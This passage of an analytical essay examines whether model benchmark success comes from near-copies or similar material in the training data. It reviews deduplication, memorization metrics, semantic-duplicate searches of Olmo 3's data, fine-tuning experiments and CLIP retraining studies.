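Comparing meanings instead of strings would find more matches. One way is to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The slides *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) describe this method as too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens.

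### Deleting a text and asking for it again

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested how well n-gram matching identifies what a model has learned from. They trained models with GPT-2's design and 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 sequences. They deleted these sequences from the data, trained a new model from scratch and gave it the same openings.

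When the researchers deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens, the new models still completed up to 40 percent of the sequences. They then deleted every 50-token window that shared even one n-gram with any of the sequences. At n = 5, the new model could complete only about 1 percent of the sequences, or roughly 1,500.

The surviving sequences show that exact matching can miss near-duplicates. One was the famous passage of the Declaration of Independence with the words "(and women)" inserted. Deleting that variant left the ordinary text in place, and the model could reconstruct most of the variant from it. Others were website templates that differ only in a name or a date. Liu and colleagues searched the original corpus for text similar to a few randomly chosen surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one.

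The 5-gram filter has the opposite fault and matches too much text. Deleting exact copies removed about 0.05 percent of the corpus, while deleting 5-gram matches removed 31 percent. Much of that text may have shared little more than a common phrase with the memorized sequences. A researcher who counted all of it as similar would find that the data cover almost anything.

The 40 percent would refute the near-copy version only if "copy" meant an exact match of all 50 tokens, which most defenders would reasonably say they never meant. The last 1 percent is more interesting because those sequences shared no 5-gram with the remaining training data. They were mostly patterns, such as the ten times table, the alphabet with dashes between the letters, or a list of American states. The new model continued them correctly, so the near-copy version is false as a general claim if a near-copy only has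 to share one 5-gram. But this doesn't refute the same-method version, since the remaining data contained plenty of other counting and listing. Liu and colleagues report no case of what they call "creative generalization", but we shouldn't expect many from this design, because it tested whether small models could recite web pages, not whether they could solve problems.

### Learning a text from scrambled copies

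In another experiment, Liu and colleagues added text instead of deleting it. They chose three passages of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have trained on, including part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and part of a Google post about a quantum chip. They made 2,000 corrupted versions of each passage and trained existing models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on these versions.

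They corrupted the text in several ways. Replacing tokens at short intervals with random ones leaves no long n-gram of the original intact. Randomly changing the case of letters, as in "GrEAtESt", keeps the words readable but makes the tokenizer split them differently, so a search for matching tokens finds almost nothing. Even the smallest model could reproduce a passage after training on versions with about half of the tokens replaced, because different tokens were replaced in each version. Models mostly failed to reproduce a passage when it was cut into 25-token pieces surrounded by random tokens. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

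In these cases the training data covered the passage completely, but an n-gram search would have found nothing. A dishonest developer could use the same trick to train on a benchmark and still pass a contamination check. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens by accident, and Liu and colleagues say they did not manage to get the same effect from natural text. But it shows that failing to find a match is weak evidence that even a particular text is absent from the training data. It is weaker evidence that a task is absent, because the same problem can appear in entirely different words, and string filters catch few such duplicates.

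### Text that is predictable anyway

The surviving times tables raise another problem. When a model reproduces a passage from its training data, it may have memorized the passage, or the passage may be so predictable that the model would have written it without having seen it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The full sentence may be in the corpus, but John Doe is a common placeholder name, so the model could probably have produced it without seeing that sentence.

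The correction compares P(s | p), the probability that the model continues an opening p with the ending s, with P(s), its average probability of producing s after openings drawn at random from the training data. A passage counts as memorized only if P(s | p) exceeds a minimum and the ratio P(s | p) / P(s) exceeds a threshold. Suppose an ending has a probability of 0.2 after its own opening. If its average probability after other openings is 0.0001, the ratio is 2,000, and the model has learned to associate the ending with that opening. If the average is 0.1, the ratio is only 2, and the model also often produces the ending after other openings.

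To check the measure, Tiwari and colleagues took 50 passages from a Wikipedia corpus. They removed each one in turn, retrained a small model and recorded how much less probable the passage became. These drops in probability correlated with their ratio at 0.71. They then applied the measure to the larger models OPT and LLaMA. In the largest of these, 55 to 90 percent of the passages that earlier methods would have labeled as memorized failed the new criterion. These percentages depend on the threshold, which the researchers set at the average ratio for endings they already considered easy to predict.

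The correction is useful in a copyright dispute, but it does little to weaken the coverage claim. The "common" endings were often names of places, politicians and celebrities, which a model can predict because it has read them many times. "United States of America" occurs about 500 times in the Wikipedia corpus alone. If a passage fails the criterion, the model probably didn't need that passage, which is evidence against the claim that it copied from it. But a defender of the coverage claim can reply that the model learned the ending from other passages that contain it.

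### Pairing questions with answers

Exact reproduction is a small part of what people use language models for, so to explain a right answer by the training data, we need to count something closer to the task. Early studies counted single terms. Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that models did arithmetic more accurately with numbers that were frequent in the corpus. We would not expect this if the models were applying a dependable rule for addition. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that models answered factual questions better when more training documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer.

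Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, extended this approach to other tasks with what they call task-grams. A task-gram is a pair of phrases, one from a task's input and one from its output, that are close in meaning according to an embedding model. For translation into Spanish, one such pair is "results of the vote" and "resultados de la votación". For factual questions, the output phrase is the whole answer. The researchers then search the corpus for documents that contain both phrases, however far apart, and calculate

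P(output phrase | input phrase) = C(both phrases) / C(input phrase)

where C is a count in the corpus. If "capital of Australia" occurred 1,000 times and 600 documents contained both it and "Canberra", the estimate would be 0.6.

They compared these estimates with the probabilities that the language model gave to the same output phrases. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both methods rank the phrases in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They call this correlation "distributional memorization". Most of the models came from Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a corpus of about 207 billion tokens. Some results came from two OLMo models, trained on 3 trillion tokens.

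| Task | Correlation with corpus counts | In larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | Above 0.35 for 3-grams, below 0.25 for 5-grams | Rises |
| MMLU (exam questions), knowledge subjects | Above 0.25 for 3-grams | Falls |
| MMLU, reasoning subjects | Strongest for 5-grams | Falls |
| WMT (translation) | Not significant | – |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | Not significant | – |

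Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorization for factual questions and more on generalization for reasoning and translation. The conclusion about factual questions is plausible, since a fact such as the capital of Australia can't be deduced. But even for those questions the correlation is a modest 0.35, which accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in the rankings.

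The second half depends on a questionable definition. Wang and colleagues define generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization, so a model generalizes more when its probabilities agree less with the counts. But agreement can also be low because the chosen phrases miss what matters in the task, or because the model is bad at the task, and the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 percent of the GSM8K problems. A model that assigned probabilities at random would also show no correlation, so by this definition it would generalize very well. The GSM8K result is therefore poor evidence for the generalization claim.

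The translation result is somewhat better evidence. Larger models translated better and also produced more phrase pairs that never occurred together in any training document. That is hard to reconcile with a near-copy version of the claim, which requires each pair to appear together in the data. It fits a same-method version, because a model could learn Spanish grammar and vocabulary from other sentences.

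Wang and colleagues also found that, in models with more than 410 million parameters, performance on all four tasks generally rose with the number of matching phrase pairs in the corpus. They had checked that no test item shared an 8-gram or 14-gram with the Pile, which rules out long exact copies but, as the deletion experiment showed, not near-duplicates. They acknowledge that the rising scores could come from either memorization or better generalization where there is more relevant data, so the pattern fits both claims. Another possible explanation is that questions about popular subjects are easier.

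Wang and colleagues used their findings to try to raise scores, rewriting the instruction in the prompt so that its phrases were either more or less common in the corpus. With the common wording, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model answered 36.4 percent of the TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 29.8 percent for the rare wording. On GSM8K the rare wording did better, but the gap, 3.1 percent compared with 2.5 percent, is too small to support a conclusion. The experiment shows that familiar wording can help a model give an answer, but not how the model learned it.

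### Counts during training

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) later tracked the correlation during training, using saved versions of Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They compared each model's probabilities on TriviaQA with those of a simple program that predicts the next token from the longest preceding string it can find in the corpus. The agreement rose early in training, peaked and then leveled off or fell slightly. Most of the improvement in TriviaQA accuracy came after the peak.

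If a growing match with the corpus explained the models' success, the two curves should have risen together. But this comparison tests only short strings, because in 89 percent of cases the longest string the program could find was at most five tokens. A defender of the coverage claim can reply that the models were by then learning which names occur together across a whole document, which task-grams are meant to capture. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational, so the findings don't establish what caused the later improvement.

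### Same meaning, rarer words

A researcher can change the wording of a question and keep its meaning, instead of comparing easy questions with hard ones. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli did this in *Lexical Popularity* (2026) with two OLMo and two Pythia models. They first rated each test item by how common its 7-grams were in the model's training corpus. The models tended to score higher on items with common wording, with gaps of up to 20 percent on PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, and small gaps on grammar tests.

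They then replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. The synonyms were mostly rarer in the training data than the original words. All four models did worse on every test. The largest Pythia model in the study, with 6.9 billion parameters, had these scores:

| Test | Original wording | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| COPA (likely causes and effects) | 80% | 58% |
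| PIQA (physical common sense) | 75% | 63% |
| Agreement of determiner and noun | 94% | 82% |

Each question in these tests has two options, so guessing gets half of them right. The model lost nearly three quarters of its advantage over guessing on COPA, half on PIQA and more than a quarter on the grammar test.

This result counts against the view that the models had a firm grasp of the questions' meaning. It also counts against the same-task version of the coverage claim, because a question reworded with synonyms is still the same problem, so data that covered the original should cover the new wording too. The near-copy version predicts a drop, but it predicts that scores on items without near-copies will fall to the level of guessing, and most scores stayed above that. A defender can reply that an item with rarer wording may still have a near-copy in the training data, and the study set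 no threshold below which an item counted as uncovered.

Some of the drop may be unrelated to training data. A language model checked a sample of the reworded sentences and judged that about 95 percent kept their meaning, so a few questions may have changed. Rare or stilted synonyms could also make a question harder for people.

Ruzzetti and colleagues also tested whether the models succeeded because they had memorized the test items. They gave each model the first half of an item and measured how well it reproduced the second half. These scores predicted which questions the model would answer correctly no better than assuming it got every one right. Memorizing test items therefore doesn't explain these models' successes, although common wording clearly helped them.

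## Searching for the same task in other words, and training on what is found

To test the same-task version of the coverage claim, researchers have to search for reworded and translated questions that string filters miss, then check whether those questions affect scores.

### Reworded test questions

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model reword benchmark questions until an n-gram check no longer matched them to the originals. They then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on the reworded questions. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.8 to 85.9 percent on the exam questions of MMLU, and from 28.7 to 95.3 percent on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions raised its score there to 80.9 percent. Because the researchers tested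 the model on the original versions of the questions it had trained on, the experiment shows how much a developer could raise a score by cheating, but it doesn't show where any model's ordinary score came from.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, looked for duplicates that were already in two open corpora. They searched for code similar to the reference solutions of short programming problems, by counting the edits that separate two programs and by running a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names. One of their benchmarks was MBPP, a set of beginners' Python problems. The model StarCoderBase solved 72 percent of the tenth of MBPP problems whose solutions most resembled its training code, and 22 percent of the tenth whose solutions resembled it least. Easier problems don't seem to explain the gap,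 even though simple programs are both easier to write and more common. Two model families trained on a different corpus generally did worse on the MBPP problems that StarCoderBase had seen than on the rest.

The same study contains evidence against the coverage claim. Riddell and colleagues removed every MBPP problem for which they had found training code with a similarity score above 80 out of 100. StarCoderBase still solved 29.7 percent of the remaining problems, compared with 41.6 percent of the full set. A model is very unlikely to write a working program by guessing, so a defender of the claim who had set the threshold for coverage at 80 in advance would have expected a score near zero. The defender can reply that the search covered only part of the corpus and compared solutions, so it could have missed a program that does the same job in a different way.

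### A search of Olmo 3's training data

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger search, of the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its corpus. The researchers looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items worded differently from a test item but with the same underlying logic, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the test item.

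Read literally, this definition would make the coverage claim impossible to disprove. If a model trained on one murder mystery could then solve another, the first would count as a duplicate of the second, so every success would have a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues avoid the problem by having a judge decide whether two texts are duplicates from the texts alone, without looking at what any model learned from them.

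The researchers first computed embeddings for five datasets, which comprised all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1 percent of its pretraining data. They ranked the texts by cosine similarity to each test item, a score that is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For MBPP and for CodeForces, a set of programming competition problems, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged 100 highly ranked matches per test item from each dataset. The larger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the matches that Flash had accepted.

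One MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a string such as 11000010001. The duplicate in Olmo 3's data asks for the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list of numbers. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second, so the same short algorithm solves both. This substitution isn't in the training item, and a model that works it out itself has done some of what people usually mean by generalizing.

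When the researchers sorted the duplicates by type, 63.2 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9 percent of the MBPP pairs were different problems that the same algorithm solves. Only 9.9 and 19.3 percent were ordinary paraphrases. The judges' instructions were also looser than the definition. For CodeForces, the second judge had to accept a training problem that gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem, even if that wasn't enough to solve the problem. The search therefore tests something between the same-task version and the same-method version, so a defender can't cite its results as if every duplicate were the same question in other words.

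### How many items have a duplicate

Every MBPP item had at least one duplicate among its 100 closest matches per dataset, and so did 75.9 percent of the CodeForces items. Counting only the single closest match would have lowered the CodeForces share to 28.4 percent. The share of items that count as "covered" therefore depends on how many matches are checked. Searching deeper is legitimate, since a duplicate ranked 80th is still a duplicate, but a coverage figure means little without the search depth. The remaining 24 percent of CodeForces items may also be covered, because their duplicates may be further down the list or in the 99 percent of pretraining data that nobody searched.

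Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts against their own labels for 190 items. The judge accepted at least 96 percent of the pairs that stated the same task. It missed 30.4 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5 percent of the MBPP pairs in which the training problem was more general and included the test problem. It accepted at most 5.5 percent of non-duplicate pairs. The researchers conclude that their figures are lower bounds.

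That doesn't follow automatically, because one false duplicate is enough to make an item count as covered. The judge wrongly accepted about 5 percent of unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates. If it made such errors independently on 100 unrelated matches per item, more than 99 percent of items would get at least one false duplicate before the second check. The MBPP result still holds, because the closest match was a duplicate for about 90 percent of the items. The judge accepted none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labelled sample, which is reassuring, but there were only 23.

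Olmo 3 solved only 46.4 percent of the MBPP items the researchers tested it on, although every item had a duplicate in the data. This is compatible with the coverage claim, on which similar data are necessary for success but not sufficient. However, because every item had a duplicate, duplicates can't explain why the model solved some items and not others.

A more direct test would compare Olmo 3's scores on CodeForces items with and without duplicates. If the same-task version is right, Olmo 3 should fail on the items without duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues did not include CodeForces in their experiments on scores, and the comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because the easier problems were more likely to have duplicates.

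### Why the standard filters miss them

The researchers also ran the duplicate pairs through the filters developers use for decontamination. No single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the CodeForces pairs or 0.3 percent of the MBPP pairs, and together they removed 10.9 and 0.6 percent.

These are shares of pairs of one test item and one training item, so they can't be compared with the shares of items above. If an item has 40 duplicates and a filter removes 39, the filter has removed nearly all the pairs but the item is still covered. The design also partly explains the low removal rates. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, so the duplicates that string filters catch easily may have been gone before the search began. These filters also weren't designed to remove a different problem that needs the same algorithm.

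Some developers now also check whether training and test tasks are similar in meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items using both string matching and a semantic assessment. That makes about 5 million possible pairs, far fewer than a pretraining corpus would produce.

### Half a test set in the training data

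The search also found an accidental overlap with ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, owns which pet and so on. At least 49.5 percent of its test puzzles appeared word for word in the data for the last stage of Olmo 3's post-training. The developers have since corrected this.

Olmo 3's developers report that it scored 18 percent on ZebraLogic after the first stage of post-training, 28.4 percent after the second and 32.9 percent after the third, which accidentally included the copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates in the second stage's data. They attribute that stage's gain of 10.4 points to better general reasoning and the third stage's gain of 4.5 points to the copies. The same-task version would lead us to expect the larger gain from the stage that included the copies, but it came from the stage in whose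 data they found no duplicates. However, the stages also differed in other ways, and the first stage may have contained duplicates that the search missed.

### Training on one half and testing on the other

To find out whether duplicates help, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of the items in one half, and tested it on the original items of both. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote worked solutions for the training items. Some runs used exact copies and others used newly written semantic duplicates. A further set of runs used "look-alikes", texts from the corpus that had the highest cosine similarity to the test items but were not duplicates.

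They also tested the model on a control benchmark, a related test whose items they had not duplicated. If training on duplicates raises scores on the other half of the benchmark but not on the control, they call the result shallow generalization, meaning that the model has learned something that carries over to new items of the same kind but no further.

| Training data | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
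|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| None added | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Same logic, new story | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| Look-alikes | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| None added | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| Look-alikes | – | 22.9% | – |
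| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| None added | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Rewritten solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Look-alikes | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

The MuSR items are murder mysteries of several paragraphs. A program generates each one from a tree of facts about the suspects' means, motive and opportunity. After training on one half, the model did just as well on the other half, whose mysteries had no added duplicates. This is evidence against the same-task version, which predicts a gain only where there are duplicates. A defender who says that all MuSR mysteries are one task, because the solver always checks which suspect had the means, motive and opportunity, is defending the same-domain or same-method version instead.

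On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies helped somewhat on both halves of the test, but training on paraphrases made no clear difference. Training on puzzles that the researchers had shuffled, paraphrased and moved to new subject matter lowered the score to about 28 percent. If a model succeeds by having seen the same problem in other words, the paraphrases should have raised the score at least on the half that was paraphrased. The other half was also not new to the model, since about half of all the test puzzles were already in its data.

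MBPP is the only case where exact copies had the effect expected of memorized answers, raising scores by 16.6 points on the copied half and 2.4 on the other. The rewritten solutions raised scores on both halves, by 8.7 and 7.2 points.

### Were the gains shallow?

The case for shallow generalization depends on the control benchmarks, and two of the three were poor. TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, also consists of mysteries, but Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on it, and guessing gets about 24 percent. A model that learned something useful about mysteries could easily still fail these harder ones. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, is unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles. It asks school science questions, and we wouldn't expect practice at logic grids to help with those. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

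The only suitable control was HumanEval, which was paired with MBPP. Its problems also require short Python programs, and Olmo 3 already solved more than half of them. The gain from training on the rewritten solutions carried over to HumanEval, where the score rose from 55.3 to 67.0 percent. The margin of error is wide because HumanEval has only 164 problems, but this result is the opposite of shallow generalization. Varied solutions may have taught the model something about programming that copies could not, since exact copies did not raise the HumanEval score. A defender of the coverage claim can reply that the rewritten solutions happened to include methods needed to solve HumanEval problems.

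### Look-alikes that taught nothing

Training on the look-alikes gave no clear gain on any benchmark and lowered the ZebraLogic score by 14 points. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that a shared topic doesn't explain the effect of duplicates. Even above an embedding cosine similarity of 0.8, only 60 to 85 percent of the pairs they examined were duplicates. A defender of the claim who defines coverage by a threshold on this score alone will therefore count many items as covered by text that doesn't help solve them.

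The comparison is weaker for MuSR than the table suggests. Even the closest texts in the search had a similarity of only about 0.4 to any MuSR item, and none of the matches resembled a MuSR mystery. For ZebraLogic, most of the look-alikes were much easier puzzles of the same kind, which may have trained the model to produce short solutions. The worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 could also account for some of the difference, if the look-alikes kept their original answers. When a weaker model wrote the solutions for the MuSR duplicates, Olmo 3 reached about 82 percent instead of 86 or 87.

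### Where did the first 66 percent come from?

Olmo 3 scored 66 percent on MuSR before the researchers added anything to its training data, with a 95 percent interval of about 60 to 72. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing would score 50 percent on average. The model therefore did better than chance on a benchmark for which the search had found no duplicates. If the training data really contained none, the same-task version of the claim is false.

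A defender will point to the 99 percent of the pretraining data that the search left out. The model would score 66 percent if it knew the answers to 80 of the 250 mysteries and guessed the rest. If each of those 80 had one duplicate in the pretraining data, the probability that a random 1 percent sample would miss them all is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 percent, so the search can't rule out this explanation. It is much better at ruling out frequent duplication, because if each of the 80 had ten duplicates, the probability of finding none would fall to about 0.03 percent.

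The same study found that Olmo 3 scored 50 percent on these mysteries before post-training, no better than guessing. Its score rose to 66 percent during post-training, and the researchers searched all of the post-training data. This makes the claim harder to defend. The duplicates could still be in the pretraining data, and post-training could merely have taught the model to answer questions in the required form, but nobody has observed either. A search of the remaining pretraining data for MuSR mysteries could settle the matter.

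The result does not count against the same-method version, because detective stories are common in any large corpus, and so is the idea that a murderer needs a motive. The generated stories may also contain some pattern of wording that reveals the culprit, in which case the model may have scored above chance without working out the mystery.

### Duplicates at a realistic rate

In the experiments described so far, the model trained on little besides duplicates. To see what happens when they are a small part of the data, Spiesberger and colleagues first estimated how common they are in practice. The judge had accepted 40 percent of a sample from the top 0.1 percent of matches for MBPP items, which suggests that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given item. They then fine-tuned three models that had not been through post-training. A "clean" run used 10,000 ordinary examples. In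 the other runs, the researchers replaced 500 of these with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the models had these scores on the other 125 mysteries:

| Model | Before training | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

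Training with semantic duplicates led to scores 10 to 11 points higher than the clean run. For Olmo, part of this gap arose because the clean run's score fell after reaching 57.4 percent at five passes, when it was slightly ahead of the run with duplicates.

After fine-tuning on exact copies, the two Qwen models showed both memorization and generalization. They scored 99 and 100 percent on the copied mysteries, so they had evidently stored the answers, but they also did better on the other mysteries than after the clean run. The clean runs themselves raised both models' scores on these other mysteries by about 8 points, although the researchers recognized no duplicates of MuSR in the fine-tuning data. A defender of the claim can attribute this gain to Qwen's pretraining data, which are closed, but not to the 10,000 fine-tuning examples.

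"Realistic" needs some qualification. The rate comes from MBPP, whose beginners' exercises are all over the web, while the search found a rate of zero for MuSR. And because the researchers duplicated 125 mysteries at once, 5 percent of the training examples were in MuSR's format. The result shows what could happen to a benchmark as widely duplicated as MBPP, but it isn't evidence that this happened to MuSR.

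These experiments also don't show where existing scores came from. If giving a student practice questions raises her mark by 10 points, it doesn't follow that her earlier mark came from practice questions. Spiesberger and colleagues write that benchmark gains are "confounded (and so partially shallow), not that they are illusory". Calling the gains confounded goes a little further than their evidence. They found that duplicates are present and that adding more can raise scores, but they did not remove any benchmark's natural duplicates to see how far its score would fall.

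### Practice at the test task

Another way to study existing scores is to give every model the same practice and see whether the differences between them disappear. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) did this with 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Models trained after November 2023 scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation, by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 on the same practice material, which for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark.

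Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attribute newer models' lead over older ones to training on the test task, rather than on the test items. Developers had begun to include questions and answers in pretraining, or to choose data by how much they improved benchmark scores. To check whether leaked test items could explain the lead, the researchers used two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. In the usual format, where the evaluator compares how probable the model finds each possible answer, newer models had no clear advantage. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Their lead on MMLU nearly vanished when the researchers removed the lettered options. A model that had memorized the answers should have kept its advantage in either format, so near copies of test items in the training data are a poor explanation of the lead.

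The same-domain version explains it much better, because the older models lacked material of the right kind and format. This may also be why training on half of MuSR helped with the other half. The model could have learned how such mysteries are built and how to set out an answer, without learning anything about the particular mysteries in the test.

Practice explains the difference between newer and older models, but it doesn't fully explain their scores. After identical practice, the models still ranged from near chance to about 70 percent on MMLU, and those trained with more computation did better. A defender of the coverage claim can reply that more computation usually means more pretraining text, and so more similar material. Testing that reply requires removing the similar material while keeping the amount of text fixed.

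## Removing similar images and retraining: two tests of CLIP

Two large experiments of this kind used images instead of text. They tested CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give each image and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a new image, CLIP compares its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a violin" and chooses the closest.

OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021 without publishing its training data, but other researchers trained an open version on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Researchers can search this collection, remove images and train CLIP from scratch on the rest in several days, using one machine with eight graphics processors. Largely the same group of researchers, based in Tübingen, did this in two studies, each with a different definition of "similar".

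### Sketches that were new only to ImageNet

The training images in ImageNet are nearly all photographs, sorted into 1,000 classes. To test whether models trained on them could recognize the same things in unfamiliar forms, researchers built ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,889 sketches, and ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, sculptures and other renditions. ImageNet-trained models did poorly on these tests and CLIP did much better, which many researchers took as evidence that CLIP could generalize to new kinds of images. But CLIP was trained on images from the web, where sketches and paintings are common, so they may not have been new to it.

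Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1 percent of the sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04 percent in ImageNet. They measured how close a test image t comes to a training set D by its nearest-neighbor similarity:

s(t, D) = max cos(f(t), f(x)), over all images x in D

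Here f(x) is the embedding of image x from an existing CLIP model, and cos is cosine similarity. A score close to 1 means that D contains a copy of the test image or another image with a very similar embedding.

CLIP correctly classified 35 percent of the sketches with a nearest-neighbor similarity of about 0.38 and 69 percent of those with a similarity near 1. Both the coverage claim and the generalization claim predict such a rise. The rise could also have another cause, since the sketches people copy most often may be the clearest.

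The researchers then removed images and retrained CLIP, starting from a version of LAION with about 200 million images and few duplicates. When they removed the 100 million images least similar to the sketches, accuracy on sketches rose slightly, from 48.6 to 50.2 percent. When they removed the most similar images, accuracy fell much faster than when they removed images at random. CLIP therefore depends on images that resemble the sketches in some way. But the researchers removed at least 50 million images at a time, far more than the near-copies, so these runs can't show what kind of resemblance matters.

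### Closing the similarity gap

For a more precise test, Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared LAION with ImageNet. They call the full set of nearest-neighbor scores, one for each test image, the "similarity gap" between a training set and a test set. About 98 percent of the sketches had a closer neighbor in LAION-400M than in ImageNet. The researchers made the two gaps equal in five steps:

1. Add ImageNet's training images to the 200 million LAION images.
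2. For one test sketch, find the most similar image in ImageNet and record its score.
3. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than that.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all the other sketches.
5. Train a new CLIP on what remains and test it on the sketches.

Suppose the ImageNet photograph closest to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.55 to it. Any LAION image whose similarity to the sketch is above 0.55 must then be removed. This includes all copies of the sketch and probably most other sketches of violins, but sketches of trumpets may stay.

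The researchers repeated the procedure for five other test sets and trained a separate model each time. These were the scores:

| Test set | Images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet's own test photographs | 0.38 million | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newer photographs) | 0.27 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |
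| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 0.14 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ObjectNet (unusual angles and positions) | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |

Removing the 12.4 million similar images for all six tests at once lowered accuracy to 44.1 percent on sketches and 67.9 percent on ImageNet-R.

An ImageNet-trained model that matches the first row's model on ordinary photographs should classify about 14 percent of the sketches correctly. If close matches explained CLIP's advantage, its accuracy should have fallen to about that level. It fell only to 44.8 percent, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that high similarity between training and test images is not enough to explain CLIP's performance.

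These results count strongly against the claim that models succeed only on near-copies of their training data. By the study's measure, only 18 of the 50,889 sketches have a near-duplicate in ImageNet, and the procedure left no image in LAION that was closer to a sketch than its closest match in ImageNet. The retrained model still classified about 22,800 sketches correctly, while guessing among the 1,000 classes would get about 50 right.

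A defender of the claim can reply that the procedure equalizes only the single closest match, and that many moderately similar images might together help the model as much as one near-copy would. The researchers counted 8.9 million remaining LAION images whose similarity to a sketch was at least 90 percent of the permitted maximum, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. The reply is reasonable, but it replaces the near-copy version of the claim with a broader one, which needs its own test.

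### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged that the first study had left most of LAION's sketches in place, and asked whether CLIP could learn to recognize a sketch of a dog from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. They wrote that measuring performance without any sketches would require a nearly perfect classifier to find them all, and they weren't sure how it should treat tattoos or small drawings on objects in photographs.

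A year later most of the group, with some new members, built one. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sample contamination, where the training data contain copies or near-copies of particular test images, from domain contamination, where they contain other images in the same style as the test images, whatever those images show. For example, if the test includes a sketch of a violin, a sketch of a trumpet in the training data is domain contamination.

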